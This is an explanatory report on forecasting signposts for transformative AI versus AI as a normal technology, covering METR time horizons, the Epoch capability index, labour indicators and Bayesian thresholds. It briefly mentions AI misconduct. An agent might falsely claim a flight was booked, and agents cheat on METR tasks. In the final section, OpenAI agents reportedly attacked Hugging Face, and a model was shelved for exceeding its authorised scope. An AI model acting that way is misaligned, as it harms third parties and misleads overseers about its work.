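# Signposts for AI forecasts: capability plateaus, autonomous multi-day work and labour data

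## The two forecasts and where they part

Forecasters disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Some expect it to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and firms adapting along the way. Others expect AI to take over AI research, and then most other work, within a few years. People who have to plan ahead, from ministry officials to students choosing a degree, want to know early which forecast is right, so both camps look for signposts. A signpost is an observation, specified in advance, that is more likely under one forecast than the other. Passing a certain exam isn't a signpost if both camps expect AI to pass it.

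Two texts published two weeks apart in April 2025 set the terms of the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view that AI's effects will take decades to spread, because adoption and real-world feedback limit their pace. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) presented the transformative view as a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research, then most work, and the economy departs from past trends within years. The two sides disagree more deeply about cause and effect than about dates, though the dates attract most of the attention.

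### Methods, products, adoption, adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text) behind today's chatbots. Companies turn the methods into products. Individuals and firms decide to use the products (adoption). In the last stage, which is slow, firms reorganise and norms and laws change so that use can spread. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call this wider process diffusion. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals who build simple apps with AI and, for the last stage, "extreme personalization".

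Each stage has its own speed limit, and errors often slow the step from method to product. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the validation data contained the answer. Safety can also slow development, as Narayanan and Kapoor show by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. The cars went through the same kind of learning loop for more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

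They call this a gap between capability and reliability. Reliability covers how consistently a system succeeds at work it can do, across repeated or varied runs, and how bad its failures are. A system that books nine trips correctly and sends the tenth traveller to the wrong country is capable but unreliable, and few firms would let it work alone.

They rely on Paul David's study of electrification for the last stage. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Productivity rose once factory owners had redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

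Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, in Second Thoughts, identifies the argument's most important claim, which is that later stages also inform earlier ones. Developers learn what to build next from how people use what they last built, so invention cannot run far ahead of deployment. If that holds for AI in general, no laboratory working on its own can reach AI that matches people at everything.

The normal-technology view does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that readers had warmed to their thesis after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model. They wrote that the effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. One much-discussed signpost is a capability plateau, which means a lasting fall in the rate at which the best AI systems improve (as distinct from a test on which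 they have reached the top score). A plateau would seriously damage the transformative view, which depends on capability gains, but fast progress alone would not count against the normal-technology view.

### Research first, then everything else

The transformative forecast starts inside a few AI companies. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says his team forecast that AI would automate all coding, then all of AI research, including the parts that involve no code, and then become superintelligent, which he defines as much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Automating research comes early in the forecast because a more capable AI does faster research, which produces a still more capable AI sooner.

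The scenario measures this loop with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress (more computing power supplies the rest), and it includes the time that experiments take to run. In their story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By March 2027 a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, which they equate with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But the multiplier reaches only 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and the AI still lacks "research taste", the ability to choose well what to study next. Once AI has that too, progress accelerates sharply. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about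 a year, and in 2028 robots start building more robots.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not assume that the loop runs for ever. In their example, the compute needed to train a given model halves every year under human researchers. If the multiplier jumps to 100, it halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the limits after another five to ten years, automated research would reach them in roughly 18 to 36 days. Much therefore depends on how far away the limits are, which is harder to measure than speed.

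The team relied heavily on time horizons as evidence that automated coding might be near. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* projected that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could complete software tasks that take people years with 80% reliability by March 2027.

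Lifland acknowledges that forecasters have little evidence for choosing how sharply the curve bends upward. He told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about the capability that a fully automated coder needs. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the human times come from people who succeeded at the task. If one person in 10,000 can do a job in an hour and an AI manages it 30% of the time, the AI's 50% horizon is below an hour, even though the AI beats nearly everyone at that job.

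Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that the scenario is just "one of many possible futures". Its dates were earlier than its main authors' median forecasts, which by late 2025 fell between 2030 and 2035. If 2027 passes without the events it describes, that would be a poor reason to drop its causal argument.

### What both sides expect before 2030

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop whose participants included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought both groups together to write down where they agreed, and Asterisk published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

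Much of the article relies on the concept of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology until companies build strong AGI. During that period, when AI automates one task, people switch to another. When it automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up without exploding. Industries hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and rebuild their workflows. Both sides also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their view will then have failed or stopped being useful.

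The two groups also agree that most existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, will likely saturate in the next few years. A benchmark is saturated when AI matches or beats human experts on every task in it. The groups call it only "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single system will saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025.

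Yet none of them would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They have in mind an AI that gets lost on the page, books nothing and reports that it has booked the flight, which is a worse failure than a human travel agent picking an inconvenient hour. They expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with humans still employed to do most things.

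Because the forecasts agree on these points, most AI news of the next few years will fit both. Examples include a record test score, a ridiculous mistake by a shopping agent, and a modest speed-up at a company that automates part of its research.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. If the result stands, both sides were probably too cautious. But it is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because most of the limits on speed they describe come from trials such as those on patients or public roads, and mathematics, like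 chess, doesn't need them.

Both sides accept that benchmark scores overstate usefulness, and their remaining dispute is partly about how much. Kokotajlo's side thinks the gap is small enough that some tests of research engineering are good evidence of how close automated AI research is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI.

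The two sides disagree more sharply about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is about the closest the two sides have come to agreeing on a signpost. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They doubt the value of persuasion experiments in which subjects only give up a small sum to charity.

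In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a chart of how far AI had automated the company's own research. Narayanan replied that even 100% automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He pointed to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster. On his argument, the share of tasks that AI performs is a poor signpost, and the pace of the resulting research is a better one, though he also thinks nobody can measure true progress while it is happening.

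Both sides closed the Asterisk article by saying they were working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through benchmarks, into an early-warning system that would flag when agents cross capability thresholds in different fields. They think crossing these thresholds is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

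### Outcomes in between

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that the two views are coherent wholes with different accounts of cause, and that anyone who mixes them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a fair warning about arguments, but a chain of causes can break at any link, and the outcome then matches neither forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the transformative view into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society, and observes that each combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A reader can take these claims one at a time, accepting a direction but doubting the speed. The two texts of 2025 then become points on a range.

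In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. AI systems would then keep improving quickly without a runaway. The loop could instead sustain itself inside the AI companies while hospitals, courts and building sites adapt at their usual pace. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects holds however much progress in methods speeds up.

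Large job losses without explosive growth would also fall between the forecasts. AI could become cheap and dependable enough for firms to cut many office jobs, while physical work, regulation and the tasks AI still does badly keep total output growing at an ordinary rate. Researchers look for early signs of this by comparing employment in occupations highly exposed to AI with employment elsewhere. Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not mean that jobs will disappear, since a tool that makes a service cheaper can raise demand for the people who provide it.

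Job losses in a few exposed occupations would do little to show which forecast is right. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay already lists copywriters and translators among a small number of occupations with substantial losses, and in *AI 2027* the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026, before coding is fully automatic. Both sides expect people who lose one task to find another as long as strong AGI is absent, so it would be much stronger evidence if displaced workers across many occupations stopped finding other work. Even that would not necessarily mean strong AGI had arrived. The *AI 2027* team says in a footnote to the Asterisk article that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before then, particularly if there is a long period in which it matches top humans at most jobs but still falls short at the rest.

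## Choosing indicators and fixing thresholds in advance

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in, puts a number on how strong each observation is. In its odds form it takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who thinks the normal-technology view is four times as likely as the transformative view gives the latter odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability if the transformative view is right, divided by its probability if the normal-technology view is right.

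Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the signpost is that, by a set date, displaced workers in many occupations can no longer find other jobs. It has a 60% chance under the transformative view and a 15% chance under the normal-technology view, so the ratio is 4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, and confidence in the transformative view goes from 20% to 50%. If the date passes and displaced workers still find jobs, that is evidence too. The ratio is then 40% divided by 85%, or about 0.47, and confidence falls to just under 11%. (The percentages assume that one of the two views must be right. A reader who also gives weight to outcomes in between can do the same sum for each pair.)

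Benchmark saturation is a weak signpost because both camps expect it. If one camp puts its probability at 95% and the other at 90% (invented numbers again), the ratio is 1.06, and confidence in the first camp's view rises from 20% to just under 21%. A failure to saturate would be more informative, because the ratio would be 5% to 10%, or 0.5, and confidence would fall from 20% to about 11%.

### What makes an indicator usable

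An indicator can distinguish between the two views only if they predict different values for it. It also has to change early enough for people to act on it. For example, a statistic that settles the question after graduation is of little use to a student choosing a degree.

An indicator should be hard to game, which rules out some popular measures. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 analysis from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the share of lines written by AI has no clear relationship to useful output. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40% at a time when it probably wrote most of the code they committed. A company can also raise the share by having AI write longer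 programs or more throwaway scripts, without necessarily finishing any product sooner.

The data should be public and come out regularly. A few companies hold much of the best evidence on AI research, and they choose when to release a figure and how to define it. A single release cannot show a trend, and a company can withhold bad numbers.

Someone has to write the threshold down before the data arrive. Otherwise each camp will decide what counts as large after seeing the number. A usable threshold specifies the quantity, the date, the data source and the person or body that decides whether it has been met.

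Hardly any indicator does well on all these criteria. The amount by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies changes early, but outsiders can rarely check it. Official employment figures are published regularly but respond late.

### Early signs and late ones

Leading indicators move before the change that people care about, and their movement usually has several possible explanations. Time horizons, for example, depend on the tasks used to measure them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same system can therefore have horizons that differ by a factor of 40 or more.

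The gap comes from how easily an AI can check its work. When tests are easy to write and run, it can keep fixing its work until they pass, so a mistake seldom ruins the result. Redwood's set-up did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on two large software projects of this kind. On a hard AI research task, it did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. A record time horizon could therefore mean that automated research is close, or only that AI has become very good at work that is easy to test. Any threshold for time horizons has to specify the kind of task as well as the success rate.

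Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity by measuring something closer to the event they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now also bases forecasts on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up writing software. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports much less uncertainty about the level of uplift that would correspond to a fully automated coder than about the corresponding time horizon. But coding uplift is still an indirect measure of how much AI speeds up research. Redwood Research estimates that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

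Lagging indicators are easier to interpret but arrive late, even in fast scenarios. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, personally expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. But he expects job losses to come in stages, partly because robots take time to build, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, the share of Americans in the labour force falls from 62% to 55%, but only by 2050, as the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Доведеться жити на виплати*. Stable employment figures in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about which view is right.

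Early, ambiguous signs and later, clearer data can guide different decisions. A ministry could start drafting a retraining scheme on an early sign, since a draft costs little, and wait for clearer data before spending heavily.

### Artificial canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter first published in 2021, was an earlier attempt to find leading indicators systematically by looking for the few advances that would unlock many others.

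In their method, organisers first ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the techniques they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. People answer these questions better than "when will machines match humans?". Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck for something important.

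As an illustration, they used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from performing like an average adult on economically relevant tasks. Three candidates came out:

- representations that split an input into parts the system can recombine
- flexible memory
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as another person's intentions

Cremer and Whittlestone drew this graph themselves, without the group discussion that the method calls for, and they called it far from definitive.

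None of the three candidates came with a score or a date, so two people could still disagree today about whether AI has flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone also recommended a low bar for calling something a canary, because a false alarm wastes some monitoring effort while a missed warning could do far more harm. A low bar is sensible for a regulator deciding what to watch, but it works less well for choosing between forecasts. A signpost that is easy to trigger will probably appear under both forecasts, which pushes its likelihood ratio towards 1.

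Their question about which milestone unlocks the rest is still a good one, and for the transformative view the answer is automated AI research.

### Making "powerful AI" checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The prediction is nearly impossible to score as written, because a system might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be unable to run a laboratory's computing work for a week.

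Redwood Research made it checkable by asking what such a system could automate. It settled on three things:

- AI research itself, with virtually no human help and at least as fast as people would advance it
- the research work that people can do remotely, at almost any single company in most of the relevant scientific fields
- the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

It then set a deadline of the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". If AI is obviously incapable of all three at that point, the prediction has failed. Redwood treats automating AI research as the minimum, because the prediction clearly implies it and employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. The other two could take longer to settle, since an AI needs time to learn the details of a job and a company might not release its best system.

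The prediction also lacked a probability. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", and Redwood took this to mean about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%. On those numbers, the odds on Anthropic's view over Redwood's would rise by a factor of about 8 if the prediction came true, but would fall only by roughly half if it didn't. Redwood likewise warned against reading too much into a single miss.

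In the LessWrong comments on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, one reader checked the 6% using METR's trend, which had held for six years. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, puts the chance that the trend holds for another year at 7/8. The chance of a break within two years is then about 22%. If half of the breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is about 11%. The chance of powerful AI in time should be lower, since most upward breaks would be too small to produce it. This method is crude, but it lets a forecaster get a rough probability from a track record.

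To avoid waiting until July 2027, Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027, compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. On that path, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and 5 times in September. The tasks that AI usually completes would grow from a day's work to two weeks' and then to many months', and AI would fully automate research engineering by December. Redwood itself expected AI to make engineers only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026 and typically to complete tasks that take people nearly a day, so the two paths would already be far apart by June.

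The forecast also specified in advance how its estimates would change. If June 2026 looked like the fast path, its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio a little under 3. If 2026 went as predicted, its expected dates would move slightly later. Most forecasters leave this step out, though it is what stops them from deciding afterwards how much a result should have mattered.

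By late October 2026, AI had not met the minimum test. CBS News wrote in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop" on AI research as Anthropic's core business plan, which suggests that the company has yet to do it. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, describes powerful AI as still "on the horizon".

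Meanwhile the forecast date has become less precise and now depends on a condition. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability, continue for "only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The original prediction stays open until July 2027, but it will probably fail. Redwood's fast path needed events to unfold about 1.7 times as fast as in *AI 2027*. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project estimates that events are unfolding at 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace.

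Redwood Research was also wrong, but it underestimated progress. By March 2026 it had nearly doubled its probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. It said it had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times METR's, but they turned out to be about 20 times. Anthropic's date can therefore prove wrong while the transformative view becomes more plausible.

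### When people move the thresholds

Sceptics of this approach say, with some justification, that forecasters shift the threshold once they see the result. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research worries that Anthropic will not admit a missed prediction about powerful AI, or will admit it late, because it has an incentive to claim that its predictions were basically right. Critics can shift the threshold too, since a determined critic can find a human contribution in almost any discovery credited to AI.

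A written record lets other people catch anyone who does this, though it cannot prevent it. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that the best actual score was 74.5%. The group put all its quantitative predictions and their outcomes in a public spreadsheet, so anyone could disprove a later claim that the team had expected 75%.

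The same exercise shows how forecasts can be hard to score. METR's 80% coding horizon was growing about as fast as the team's model implied for the *AI 2027* scenario, but slower than a curve the team had earlier graphed by mistake. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which curve the reader uses. Redwood's definitions also shifted. Its figure of about 30% is for "parity" in AI research, a somewhat weaker milestone adapted from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and it gives perhaps 26% for full automation. Readers can correct for both differences because the forecasters disclosed them.

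Forecasters should revise their probabilities as evidence arrives but leave the threshold unchanged. The *AI 2027* team's expected dates, for example, drifted later during 2025, and two of its members moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If a test is broken, the forecaster can declare that entry void, explain why and add a new one with its own date, leaving the old one in the record.

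### Candidate signposts

Several rows below rely on the following sources. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that professionals have already been paid to complete, and its automation rate is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. ADP is a large American payroll company whose records researchers use to track employment by age.

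"Proposed here" marks round numbers chosen to be hard to reach through ordinary fluctuation. The publication lags are approximate.

| Signpost | Transformative view | Normal-technology view | Threshold and its origin | Data and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at AI companies work faster | The speed-up passes 3 and keeps climbing | It grows, but other bottlenecks limit research | 3 times as fast (Redwood Research), by the end of 2027 (proposed here) | Company surveys and reports; no schedule |
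| AI completes long engineering jobs | Common, including on messy work | Common mainly where checking is cheap | Most two-week tasks inside an AI company (Redwood Research), by the end of 2027 (proposed here) | Company reports and outside tests; weeks to months after a model's release |
| AI research runs without people | More likely than not within a decade | Unlikely, and no runaway if it happens | Virtually no human help, by 1 July 2027 (Redwood Research) | Company statements and outside evaluators; lag unknown, since a company could keep it secret |
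| Capability plateau | No lasting slowdown before AI automates research | Possible, but the view does not need one | Less than half the previous yearly gain for 18 months (proposed here) | Epoch AI's index; usually weeks after a model's release |
| AI does paid remote projects | The automation rate climbs steeply | It climbs slowly as hard cases remain | 80% by the end of 2028 (proposed here) | Remote Labor Index; no fixed schedule |
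| AI handles errands dependably | Plausible within five years of late 2025, probable within ten (Asterisk) | Likely to take much longer (Asterisk) | 99 of 100 flight bookings correct, with no false claims of success, by the end of 2030 (proposed here) | Independent agent tests; no regular series |
| Firms adopt AI | Gradual at first, then abrupt once strong AGI arrives | Gradual throughout | The share of US firms using AI doubles within 12 months (proposed here) | US Census Bureau business survey; a few weeks |
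| Job losses spread beyond early-career workers | They reach experienced workers in many occupations | They stay concentrated in a few occupations | Employment at ages 35 to 49 falls 10% in highly exposed occupations relative to others, within two years (proposed here) | ADP records, through researchers; often months |
| Displaced workers run out of other jobs | Employment falls while output grows | People move to other tasks and jobs | The US employment rate at ages 25 to 54 falls 3 points in two years while output grows (proposed here) | Bureau of Labor Statistics, about three weeks after the survey week; output figures about a month after the quarter ends |
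| Productivity breaks from its trend | A sharp, lasting rise | A gradual rise over many years | US labour productivity grows more than 5% a year for two years (proposed here) | Bureau of Labor Statistics; five to six weeks after the quarter ends, then revisions |

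## Telling a capability plateau from a test that has run out of range

A flat line on a chart of AI progress has at least four possible causes. AI may really be improving more slowly. The test may be too easy to separate the best models. A developer may have paused training or withheld a finished model. Or companies may lack the chips or electricity to train the next one. Only the first is a capability plateau, so a forecaster needs to identify the cause before changing any odds.

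The two public series that matter most here are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026 METR stopped trusting its time-horizon values above 16 hours, while scores on the ECI continued to reach new highs.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and it records their times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

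METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. For example, using natural logarithms, a hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 has a 73% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks.

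These percentages are averages over very different tasks. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time and never solved another third.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Epoch AI built its index from nearly 40 benchmarks. It gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once:

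expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

A 60% score on a hard benchmark gives a model a higher capability score, C, than 60% on an easy one. Epoch can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models have taken both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch changed its method for estimating these values in November 2026. The new method gives better-justified error ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so the change did not create or hide a plateau.

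### Both series up to November 2026

| Model | Date | METR 50% horizon | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) |
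| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 174 |

The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The faster pace continued at first, with the horizon growing twelvefold in 346 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, or doubling every 97 days.

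These values are less exact than they look. Moving to the larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model had not changed. METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, which indicates how wide those intervals are. Joining values from the old and new sets can create a false jump or hide a slowdown.

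Epoch AI's index rises in a straight line. Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The pace for models without this feature was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. These estimates all show progress speeding up, but they date the change differently.

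On that trend, the best score in early November 2026 should have been about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but "just one data point". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched it, so the high score is probably not a quirk of one company's model. It could still be a quirk of the benchmarks, since both models were tested on the same ones.

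### When a test runs out of hard tasks

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) explains that METR's original tasks take people between one second and 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, at a point that depends on a handful of failures. One faulty task can move the estimate by hours. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

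In June 2026 METR arrived at three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Epoch's index still gave a clear result for the model, a score of 161 with an interval of 159 to 164. A test has usually reached its ceiling when it stops giving reliable results but another test with harder questions still does.

METR's ceiling is easy to mistake for a plateau. Plotting "at least 16 hours" as 16 hours makes the line go flat in spring 2026, and each stronger model plotted the same way will extend the flat part. Missing models add to the confusion. In mid-August 2026 METR had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It attributes such gaps to its limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

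Longer tasks would fix the problem, but they are expensive. A 100-hour task takes a professional two and a half working weeks, and METR prefers to time several people on each task. Epoch has an easier job because it can add harder benchmarks made by others as the old ones saturate.

Even so, Epoch's index can hit a ceiling too. Its new scoring method, like the old one, uses a logistic curve, on which a score of 100% corresponds to unlimited capability, so the person fitting the curve has to substitute a slightly lower number. Treating a perfect score as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, before allowing for the slope, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within a week of Epoch's announcement. The problem will get worse as more benchmarks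 saturate, so a future flat stretch in the index will need the same check as METR's.

OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. *AI #197*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. The measure has a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, but unlike an exam, it doesn't need harder questions as models improve. However, OpenAI chooses which models to include, and outsiders cannot test the ones it keeps private.

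### Pauses, withheld models and scarce chips

In August 2026 Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

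Any of these decisions would look like a lack of progress on public charts. A shelved model gets no score on Epoch's index, however capable it is. But the 2026 pauses are not visible in the index. It reached a new record in early September, 86 days after the previous record, and another 67 days later. Neither gap was unusually long. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, placed second on its own index.

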